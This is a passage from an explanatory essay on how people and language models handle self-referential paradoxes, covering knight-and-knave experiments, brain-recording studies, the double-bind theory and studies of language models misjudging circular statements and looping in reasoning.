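Elqayam, Handley and Evans also tested whether a liar sentence disrupts a larger piece of reasoning. Their 94 participants read statements by islanders such as "If I am a knight then I live in Emerald City", together with the number of knights and knaves in each of two cities. People usually judge an "if" statement by supposing its first part and asking how likely the second part then is. If 150 knights live in Emerald City and 50 in Opal City, that likelihood is 150 out of 200, or 75%. For some participants, the statements began "If I am a knave" instead. Everyone also judged ordinary statements, such as "If I am a teacher then I live in Emerald City."

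The researchers predicted that people would treat "If I am a knight" like any other supposition, but that "If I am a knave" would overload them, because they would have to work through the liar sentence while already supposing something. They expected overloaded participants to rate the statement 0% likely to be true and, when asked separately, 0% likely to be false.

The first prediction held. The second was only partly right, because the average ratings in the liar group still rose and fell with the numbers of people in the cities. For the question about truth, they were about ten percentage points lower than in the truth-teller group. But people in the liar group gave more ratings of 0%, for both truth and falsehood, even after the researchers allowed for how often each person gave 0% to the ordinary statements. Elqayam and colleagues conclude that some people's reasoning in this group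 broke down, while others ignored the paradox and judged the "if" statement as usual.

Rating a statement as 0% likely to be true and 0% likely to be false is incoherent, since the two probabilities should add up to 100%. But it may not reflect confusion, because a person who has decided that the statement is neither true nor false has no better way to report this on a percentage scale.

Elqayam, Handley and colleagues (2008), in *On some limits of hypothetical thinking*, reported two experiments, one about Emerald City and one with more everyday content, such as a judge who says he likes pop music if he is a knave. In both experiments, the liar sentence sharply reduced people's belief in the whole statement, while the truth-teller made little difference.

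It is less clear that reasoning has failed in these cases. In Elqayam's earlier work, about 70–80% of answers to statements like "If I am a knave then snow is white" were that neither a knight nor a knave could make them. A knave could not make this statement, because it would be true. In classical logic a knight could, because an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. But most people regard such a statement as irrelevant rather than true, as Elqayam and her co-authors point out. On that reading a knight could not make it either, so "neither" is the correct answer.

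This does not explain all the results. A knave could say "If I am a knave then snow is black", because the first part would be true and the second false, making the whole statement false. Less able reasoners still tend to answer "neither". A more able minority mostly calls the statement true, which classical logic allows because a knight could say it too.

### Judging the liar sentence directly

People respond differently to paradoxical sentences without the island setting. Rudnicki and Łukowski (2019), in *Psychophysiological approach to the Liar paradox*, asked 30 students in Warsaw for their opinion of "This sentence is false". Eighteen called it false, five called it true and only seven chose "neither". Twenty-one said they had not previously known about the liar paradox.

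The island may make the contradiction easier to find. There are only two kinds of islander, so a person who wonders who could have spoken has two obvious cases to check. The students in Warsaw could simply read the sentence and pick an answer.

In surveys, more reflective people, some of whom had a little philosophical training, tended to call the liar sentence ("This sentence is false") neither true nor false. Answers also varied with people's religious belief, their gender, the logical principles they accepted, and whether they treated the problem as theoretical or practical. Some philosophers take the answer reflective people gave as evidence that the sentence really is neither. This is weak evidence, because people with philosophical training may have learned that answer. The answer also fails for "This sentence is not true", which people who answer "neither" may not have considered.

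"False" can also be a considered answer. Buridan argued that every sentence implies its own truth. On this view, "This sentence is false" implies that it is both true and false, which is impossible, so it is simply false. Rudnicki and Łukowski investigated whether people's brains respond to the sentence as this theory suggests.

Before being asked for their opinions, the students read 267 Polish sentences, one word at a time, while electrodes on their scalps recorded electrical activity. About 400 milliseconds after a word that is hard to fit into its sentence, the voltage becomes more negative. "Sun is a planet", for example, produces a larger response than "Sun is a star". The voltage averaged −0.63 microvolts both for liar sentences and for sentences that said something false about themselves, such as "This sentence is in German". It averaged −0.16 for sentences that said something true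 about themselves. The truth-teller, at −0.30, did not differ significantly from these true sentences.

Rudnicki and Łukowski conclude that the brain processes the liar sentence like a falsehood and the truth-teller like a truth. But the study had only 30 participants, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the brain processes two kinds of sentence identically. As the researchers acknowledge, the brain response also reflects how unexpected a word is, and "false" may be a more surprising way to end any sentence than "true". To rule this out, they would have needed true sentences that end in "false", such as "The claim that the Sun is a planet is false."

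Even if their interpretation is right, it applies only to a first reaction. They consider 400 milliseconds too early for conscious reasoning, and found no link between a student's brain response to a sentence and that student's later opinion of it.

A first reaction of "true" may still contribute to the collapse illusion. Rudnicki and Łukowski discuss experiments from the early 1990s in which Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements in colours that marked them as true or false. Some participants had to count backwards while they read. Later they sometimes remembered false statements as true, but they almost never remembered true statements as false. If people accept what they read until they find a reason not to, they will accept "I am telling the truth", because nothing in the sentence gives a reason to reject it.

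### Brain activity during other paradoxes

Two Greek studies compared paradoxes with ordinary logical arguments. In *Aristotle Meets Zeno*, Papageorgiou, Stachtea and colleagues (2016) recorded electrical activity in 51 people as they judged 39 valid arguments and 39 paradoxes. One paradox was Zeno's arrow, which occupies a particular space at each instant and therefore seems unable to move. The researchers counted "right" as the correct answer for the valid arguments and "wrong" for the paradoxes.

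Participants averaged 29.3 correct answers out of 39 for the valid arguments but 19.5 for the paradoxes, the score expected from guessing. Their confidence fell much less, from 82% to 77%. A brain response linked to attention and memory was stronger at the front of the head for paradoxes and towards the back for valid arguments.

Belekou, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Paradoxical Reasoning*, scanned 24 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and analysed the results of 20. Each person judged 25 paradoxes, 25 valid arguments and 25 invalid ones. They averaged 9.8 seconds on a paradox and about 8.7 seconds on an ordinary argument, and they judged about half of the paradoxes correctly. Paradoxes produced more activity in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, while ordinary arguments produced more in the parietal lobes.

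We can learn little about self-reference from these studies. Both groups describe their material as paradoxes like Zeno's, and Zeno's best-known puzzles are about motion. Belekou and colleagues did include an item about pages marked "This page was intentionally left blank", but neither group analysed self-referential items separately. The differences in brain activity could also come from the subject matter or the wording. In the scanner, an asterisk marked each paradox in advance, so participants may have approached it differently from the start.

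### Why people are puzzled but do not break down

Once a type 3 reasoner contradicts itself, it believes everything, but people who notice a contradiction do not start to believe unrelated claims. One reason is that they do not draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. The volunteers in the MRI study had learned to judge similar arguments at school but still misjudged about 16% of the ordinary ones, which were only three lines long. Even a person who knows that a contradiction implies everything in classical logic has no reason to derive unrelated claims from one.

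This keeps a contradiction from spreading but does not prevent one. Stopping early can prevent one, if a person accepts the first satisfactory answer and never reaches the step that produces the contradiction. Elqayam, Handley and Evans suggest that this habit is a form of "self-defending rationality", because the limits on people's reasoning protect it from breaking down. The habit also leads people to the wrong answer about the truth-teller. It cannot be the whole explanation, because people often do reach the contradiction in the liar sentence.

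At that point a person can stop trying to evaluate the sentence and think about it from outside. They can judge that the liar sentence is a paradox without believing the sentence or its negation. The answer "neither" may be a simple version of this judgement. People seem able to do this without training in logic. The truth-teller and the liar sentence are both ungrounded, but untrained people treat only the liar sentence as a problem.

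Participants in the experiments also had to suppose the island's rules only for the length of a puzzle. None of them believed that the island existed, so when the rules led to a contradiction, they could drop the rules without changing any of their beliefs. In Smullyan's proofs, by contrast, the visitor believes the rules and keeps believing them whatever happens.

These studies also did not use sentences about the participants' own beliefs, such as "You will never believe this sentence." The liar sentence is about its own truth, so a person's opinion of it does not affect whether it is true. To test the islander's remark on people, an experimenter would have to give them strong reasons to accept that a claim is true exactly when they never believe it. Most people would probably start to doubt the experimenter, as Smullyan advises.

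### The strange loop model

In *Why Can the Brain (and Not a Computer) Make Sense*, Fraser, Solé and De las Cuevas (2021) describe in more detail how a brain could think through a contradiction. They take the term "strange loop" from Douglas Hofstadter, who used it for a hierarchy in which moving steadily upwards leads back to the starting point.

Their model divides the relevant parts of the brain into two connected systems. One determines what a person is conscious of at each moment. The other draws conclusions from those conscious thoughts and feeds them back, so that each conclusion becomes the next conscious thought. The model also keeps track of the time to which each thought refers. Applied to the liar sentence, it works roughly as follows:

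1. The person thinks that the sentence is true.
2. The reasoning system infers that it is false, and the person becomes aware of this.
3. The person remembers having reached both conclusions and recognises that they conflict.

A brain can be in only one physical state at a time, so if being aware that the sentence is true and being aware that it is false are different states, the brain cannot be in both at once. The model is meant to solve this problem by having the two thoughts occur at different moments. The person could continue round the loop, but people pay less attention to a task as they repeat it, so eventually something else distracts them.

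Fraser and his co-authors argue that computers cannot do this and get stuck in endless loops. But a program can record that it judged the sentence true at one step and false at the next, and active logic was designed to handle contradictions in much this way. The program can also detect that it has returned to an earlier state, and stop. They describe Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as lacking the feedback found in the brain, but a Turing machine can read symbols it wrote earlier, and these can change what it does next. Like Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, their model does not identify anything a person can do that a machine cannot.

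Contradictory thoughts also probably don't require an impossible physical state. A sheet of paper can have both "The sentence is true" and "The sentence is false" written on it and still be in a single, ordinary state. A brain could likewise represent two incompatible claims at once.

Fraser and colleagues accept that the logical contradiction returns when someone reasons about the version with times added. For example, "This sentence is not true at any time" cannot be true at one moment and false at another. They report no experiment and do not fully specify the rule for how conscious thoughts change.

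The model suggests a prediction that psychologists could test. If people go round the loop until their attention fades, their opinion of the liar sentence should alternate between true and false for a while before they give up. Rudnicki and Łukowski asked each student for only one opinion, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

### The double bind

The most serious claim of psychological harm from paradox concerns schizophrenia. In 1956 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, with Don Jackson, Jay Haley and John Weakland, proposed that people may develop the illness after growing up with a kind of contradictory communication they called the double bind.

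In a double bind, someone repeatedly faces a demand backed by the threat of punishment and a second demand that conflicts with it. The second demand is often unspoken and conveyed by tone or gesture. The person cannot leave the situation or point out the conflict. In the best-known example, a young man recovering from a schizophrenic episode puts his arm around his mother when she visits him in hospital. She stiffens, so he takes his arm away. She then asks whether he no longer loves her, so he is faulted both for showing affection and for holding it back.

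Bateson and his co-authors connected this to Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types, which avoids some paradoxes by separating classes into levels. They thought people normally distinguish levels of communication, for example by using someone's tone to tell a joke from an insult. A child who is punished for reading these signals correctly might lose the ability to read them, and so confuse metaphors with literal statements, as some people with schizophrenia do.

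The theory came largely from clinical observation and proved hard to test. In 1966 Ringuette and Kennedy asked several groups of judges to read letters that parents had written to hospital patients, some of whom had schizophrenia. Even judges who knew the theory well did not agree on which letters contained double binds. If experts cannot reliably recognise a double bind, researchers cannot establish whether double binds are more common in the families of people with schizophrenia.

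Later research is also evidence against communication being the main cause of schizophrenia. Twin studies attribute roughly 80% of the variation in risk to genetic differences. Children of mothers with schizophrenia have a higher risk even when other families raise them. Strained communication in a patient's family may also be a result of the illness.

Family life may still affect vulnerable people. A long-running Finnish study of adopted children found that those with a high genetic risk were more likely to develop schizophrenia or a related disorder if their adoptive families were troubled. The study does not show that contradictory messages were the cause.

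Even if double binds do cause distress, the liar sentence would be a poor comparison. The young man faces two conflicting demands and will suffer whichever one he disobeys, but neither demand has to refer to itself. A child who depends on a parent also cannot stop believing the rules or leave, as a visitor to Smullyan's island can.

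## What do language models do with circular statements?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. Textbooks discuss the liar sentence so often that a model can label it a paradox from memory. New sets of statements, some of which only look paradoxical, are a better test of reasoning. Bae (2026) gave such sets to four models in *Phantom Paradoxes* and found that they often report a contradiction where there is none.

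### A circle with one solution

Here is one of Bae's examples:

A. B is true.
B. C is false.
C. A is false and B is true.

A depends on B, which depends on C, which depends on A and B again. Following these references never leads to a fact, so all three statements are ungrounded, like the liar sentence. But they can be given consistent truth values. If C were true, B would be false, because B claims that C is false. But C claims that B is true, so C would also be false, which is a contradiction. C must therefore be false, which makes B true, and so A is true too. This is consistent, because C is false when A is true. None of the other seven combinations of true and false works.

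Bae constructed 144 circular sets of four to six statements. The main results concern the 56 sets that have exactly one solution and meet a technical condition on the comparisons below. The model had to say whether one statement in the set was true, false or undetermined, or whether the whole set was inconsistent. The prompt defined these answers and told the model to consider every combination of truth values. Since each of the 56 sets has a solution, "inconsistent" is always the wrong answer for them.

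A model might give this answer because the problem is hard or the text is unusual, so Bae compared each circular set with three others. A "grounded twin" has the same solution but no circle. Bae made each one by replacing the references that close the circle with their values in the solution. In the example, C could become "false and true", which is false. B is then true, and so is A.

A "constraint twin" states the same conditions as formulas about variables, such as "a or not b", so no statement is about the truth of another. With nothing to follow step by step, the model has to search for the solution. The third comparison was a set of statements without a circle, whose text was about as predictable to the model as the circular text.

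### How often the models saw a contradiction

On average, the models wrongly answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for circular sets than for their grounded twins. The difference was 36.4 points for the constraint twins and 37.1 for the controls with equally predictable text.

The last figure is less independent than it looks, because Bae found a suitable control for only 171 of the 224 combinations of model and set, and in 159 of those the control was the grounded twin. The figure still counts against the idea that unusual text confuses the models. The circular text was also more predictable to all four models than the grounded text, which is further evidence against that idea.

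Difficulty alone does not explain the error either. The models answered 18% of the constraint twins correctly, compared with 32% of the circular sets and 72% of the grounded twins. But when they got a constraint twin wrong, they usually called the answer undetermined rather than calling the set inconsistent.

The word "true" makes little difference. The gap between circular sets and their grounded twins was 29.9 points with the original wording and 32.1 points when Bae rewrote the sets to describe registers that are on or off. Self-reference alone does not seem to cause the error. In a smaller experiment with ordinary sentences, models answered "inconsistent" 23.4 points more often for ungrounded self-reference than for grounded self-reference with the same truth value. That experiment used only 16 families of wording, and the gap was much larger for false sentences (37.5 points) than for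 true ones (9.4 points).

Bae concludes that the models treat a circle of truth values as a contradiction if they cannot settle it step by step, which gives the right answer for the liar sentence. The models answered "inconsistent" for 64% of the circular sets that had no solution, but also for 43% of those that had one or more. A test containing only real paradoxes would therefore reward a model for calling every circle a paradox. This also matters for training. In *ParaSuite*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly with a reward for reasoning about paradoxes. It improved on paradoxes and on general science and mathematics problems, but improvement on real paradoxes does not show that a model can recognise when a circular set has a solution.

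Revision theory, in which one repeatedly updates a guess about which statements are true, predicts the models' answers less well. In 15 of the 56 core sets, every starting guess leads to the solution. The models called these sets inconsistent only slightly less often than the other 41 (57% versus 63% for Gemma).

When Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 produced the same answer as before. The average gap between circular sets and their grounded twins hardly changed, so it is more reliable than any single answer.

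A model that classifies a consistent set of statements as inconsistent is wrong about the set, but it has not necessarily contradicted itself. People make the opposite mistake with the truth-teller when they accept the first consistent answer and stop looking for another.

### Whether the larger model errs less

The table shows each model's results on the core sets. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

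| Model | "Inconsistent" on circular sets | On grounded twins | On constraint twins | Correct on circular sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% |

The gap between circular sets and grounded twins is 44 points for the larger Llama and 12 for the smaller one, because the larger model had mostly learned to solve the grounded problems. It still wrongly called circular sets inconsistent almost as often as the smaller model, which also made this mistake on nearly half of the grounded twins.

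Size also doesn't predict the error rate well across families. Qwen has about a ninth as many parameters as the larger Llama but made the error a quarter as often. Qwen gave no usable verdict in 18 of its 112 responses to circular sets, but counting all of these as "inconsistent" would raise its error rate only to 29%. Four models are too few to show which difference in design or training explains Qwen's lower rate.

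### Looking inside the models

Bae also tested whether the models' internal activity showed that they had found the answer. Bae compared a model's internal states on 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements, and used the difference to define a "truth direction". The further a state lies along this direction, the more it resembles the model's state when it reads a true arithmetic statement.

In line with one prediction, the models' internal states at the end of the question leaned further towards the correct answer for grounded twins than for circular sets. For circular sets, the truth direction distinguished true from false answers no better than chance.

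Three of Bae's predictions failed. Bae expected the network's last layers to change the internal state more for circular sets, but on average they did not. Bae also expected attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, to spread more widely for circular sets, but it was slightly more concentrated. Finally, Bae expected the constraint twins to resemble the grounded twins internally, but the truth direction was nearly as uninformative for the constraint twins as for the circular sets.

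The models rarely called the constraint twins inconsistent, so a missing internal answer is not enough to cause the error. The successful prediction has a similar problem. The internal difference almost vanished where settling the question in the grounded twin takes two to four steps instead of one, yet the gap in wrong verdicts was 31.0 points in both groups. Bae measured the internal states before the models wrote any reasoning, so the measurements would have missed an answer that a model worked out in writing.

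### Newer models and Moore sentences

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 perform. Bae notes that closed models and models trained to reason through such puzzles may behave differently.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Moore sentences on newer models, though not the largest ones. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families whether it makes sense for a speaker called Robin to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models, like people, accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions.

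Rewording the sentence made little difference, so the models had not just memorised a phrase. Their answers also depended on what Robin was doing. When she read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added that she did not believe it, the models accepted her words more often, by 40 percentage points on average and by 53 when they wrote out their reasoning first.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about Robin's beliefs. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. Most models expected her to say that it is not safe, and ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." But when asked what might lead her to say a Moore sentence, they accepted this situation as a possible explanation. Such mismatches became more common when the models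 reasoned in writing.

The models seem to rely on a rule they have learned about the paradox. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, although this reasoning may not show how they reached their answers. The questions were all about Robin's beliefs, so they did not test how a model handles a Moore sentence about its own beliefs, which is the case that destabilises Smullyan's reasoners.

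### Reasoning that never finishes

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach a length limit. This happens with ordinary mathematics too, although it resembles a person going round in circles over the liar sentence.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. Loops were most common at low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely token.

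Smaller models in a family looped more than larger ones. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Models trained to imitate a larger model also looped more than the model they imitated, 30% compared with 4% in one case. Harder problems made most models loop more. One small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

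One explanation is that a small model cannot tell which step would make progress. Suppose its teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot distinguish the right step from four others, it spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is now the most likely step. At temperature zero, the student always picks the most likely step, so it keeps restating the fact.

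Another kind of loop does involve a contradiction. In a problem about numbers divisible by 22, a model made the same arithmetic mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again several times. It could have escaped by getting the arithmetic right. A reasoner facing the liar sentence would also keep returning to a contradiction, but without having made a mistake.

Raising the temperature removes most loops because the model sometimes picks a different step. But Pipis and colleagues found that the smaller models' responses were still much longer than their teacher's. The added randomness helps these models leave a loop, but it doesn't make them better at choosing the next step.

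### Whether self-reference causes loops

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to trigger loops. One of its seven tasks is called "Logical Paradox", but the paper's example is a puzzle about knowledge in which no statement contradicts itself. Sixteen logicians stand in a grid, each unable to see their own number, and after 35 rounds of saying that they do not know it, one of them works it out. Solving the puzzle takes a lot of reasoning about what others know.

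The "Truth-Teller Puzzles" task is closer to Bae's circular sets. In one example, 30 people stand in a circle, and each says that exactly two of the next three people are lying. The puzzle has three solutions: everyone is lying, or truth-tellers and liars alternate, with the first person being either a truth-teller or a liar.

The closed models looped less than most of the open ones. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of the problems. The highest rate for an open model at the standard setting was 62%. These rates combine all seven tasks, so they do not show whether circular statements cause more loops than long division does.

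Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with the results on contest problems. The results differ partly because their loop counts include repeated digits as well as repeated sentences. As the Qwen3 models grow from 8 to 32 billion parameters, loops of repeated sentences fall from 10% to 4% of responses, while loops of repeated digits rise from 19% to 26%. Repeated digits can be correct. In one example, the model has to give the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response ends in 700 zeros, which the benchmark counts as a loop because more than 500 digits repeat.

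Before a model starts repeating sentences word for word, it often repeats the same ideas in different words, starting many sentences with "Wait" or "But". In one loop, Qwen3-8B concluded that a problem had no solution, noted that, according to the problem, there was one, and supposed it had made a mistake. Once the text repeats, the model attends more and more to its own recent words, which makes further repetition more likely.

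To separate the effect of self-reference from that of difficulty, researchers would have to give reasoning models matched problems like Bae's and count the loops. In Bae's own results, most responses without a usable verdict had reached the length limit. Qwen gave no usable verdict in 16% of its responses to circular sets, 1% of those to grounded twins, and 27% of those to constraint twins, which contain no self-reference. This suggests that, at least for Qwen, a long search explains unfinished answers better than self-reference does.

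### Reports of inner conflict

A model might also describe a paradox as disturbing. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave 50 "paradoxes" to seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. After each one, they asked the model to reflect on whether the puzzle caused "any internal sense of conflict or dissonance".

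Each model faced the puzzles under four conditions. In one, a prompt first told it to focus on focus itself and keep feeding its output back into its input. In the other three, it first wrote about the Roman Empire, first generated ideas about consciousness, or went straight to the puzzles. A separate language model then scored each reflection from 1 to 5 for how strongly it described a present, first-person feeling. Scores were highest after the prompt about focus. In one response after that prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a "slight frustration" at having to find a married bachelor, whereas after a control prompt it said that such contradictions caused it no conflict.

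The experiment shows that an earlier prompt can change how a model writes about itself, but not that paradoxes cause the reports, because every condition used the same 50 puzzles, with no ordinary problems for comparison. The question also mentioned conflict before the model had reported any. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the reports might come from training or simulation and do not claim that the models are conscious.

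The experiment provides even less evidence about self-referential sentences. Most of the 50 items are requests that nobody could fulfil, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while admitting that it is false, or designing a building that is infinitely tall and one inch high. A few are self-referential, including a request for a paragraph that claims to be both the shortest and the longest in existence, but none is a liar sentence. A model can refuse an impossible request, or explain why it is impossible, without deciding whether a self-referential sentence is true.
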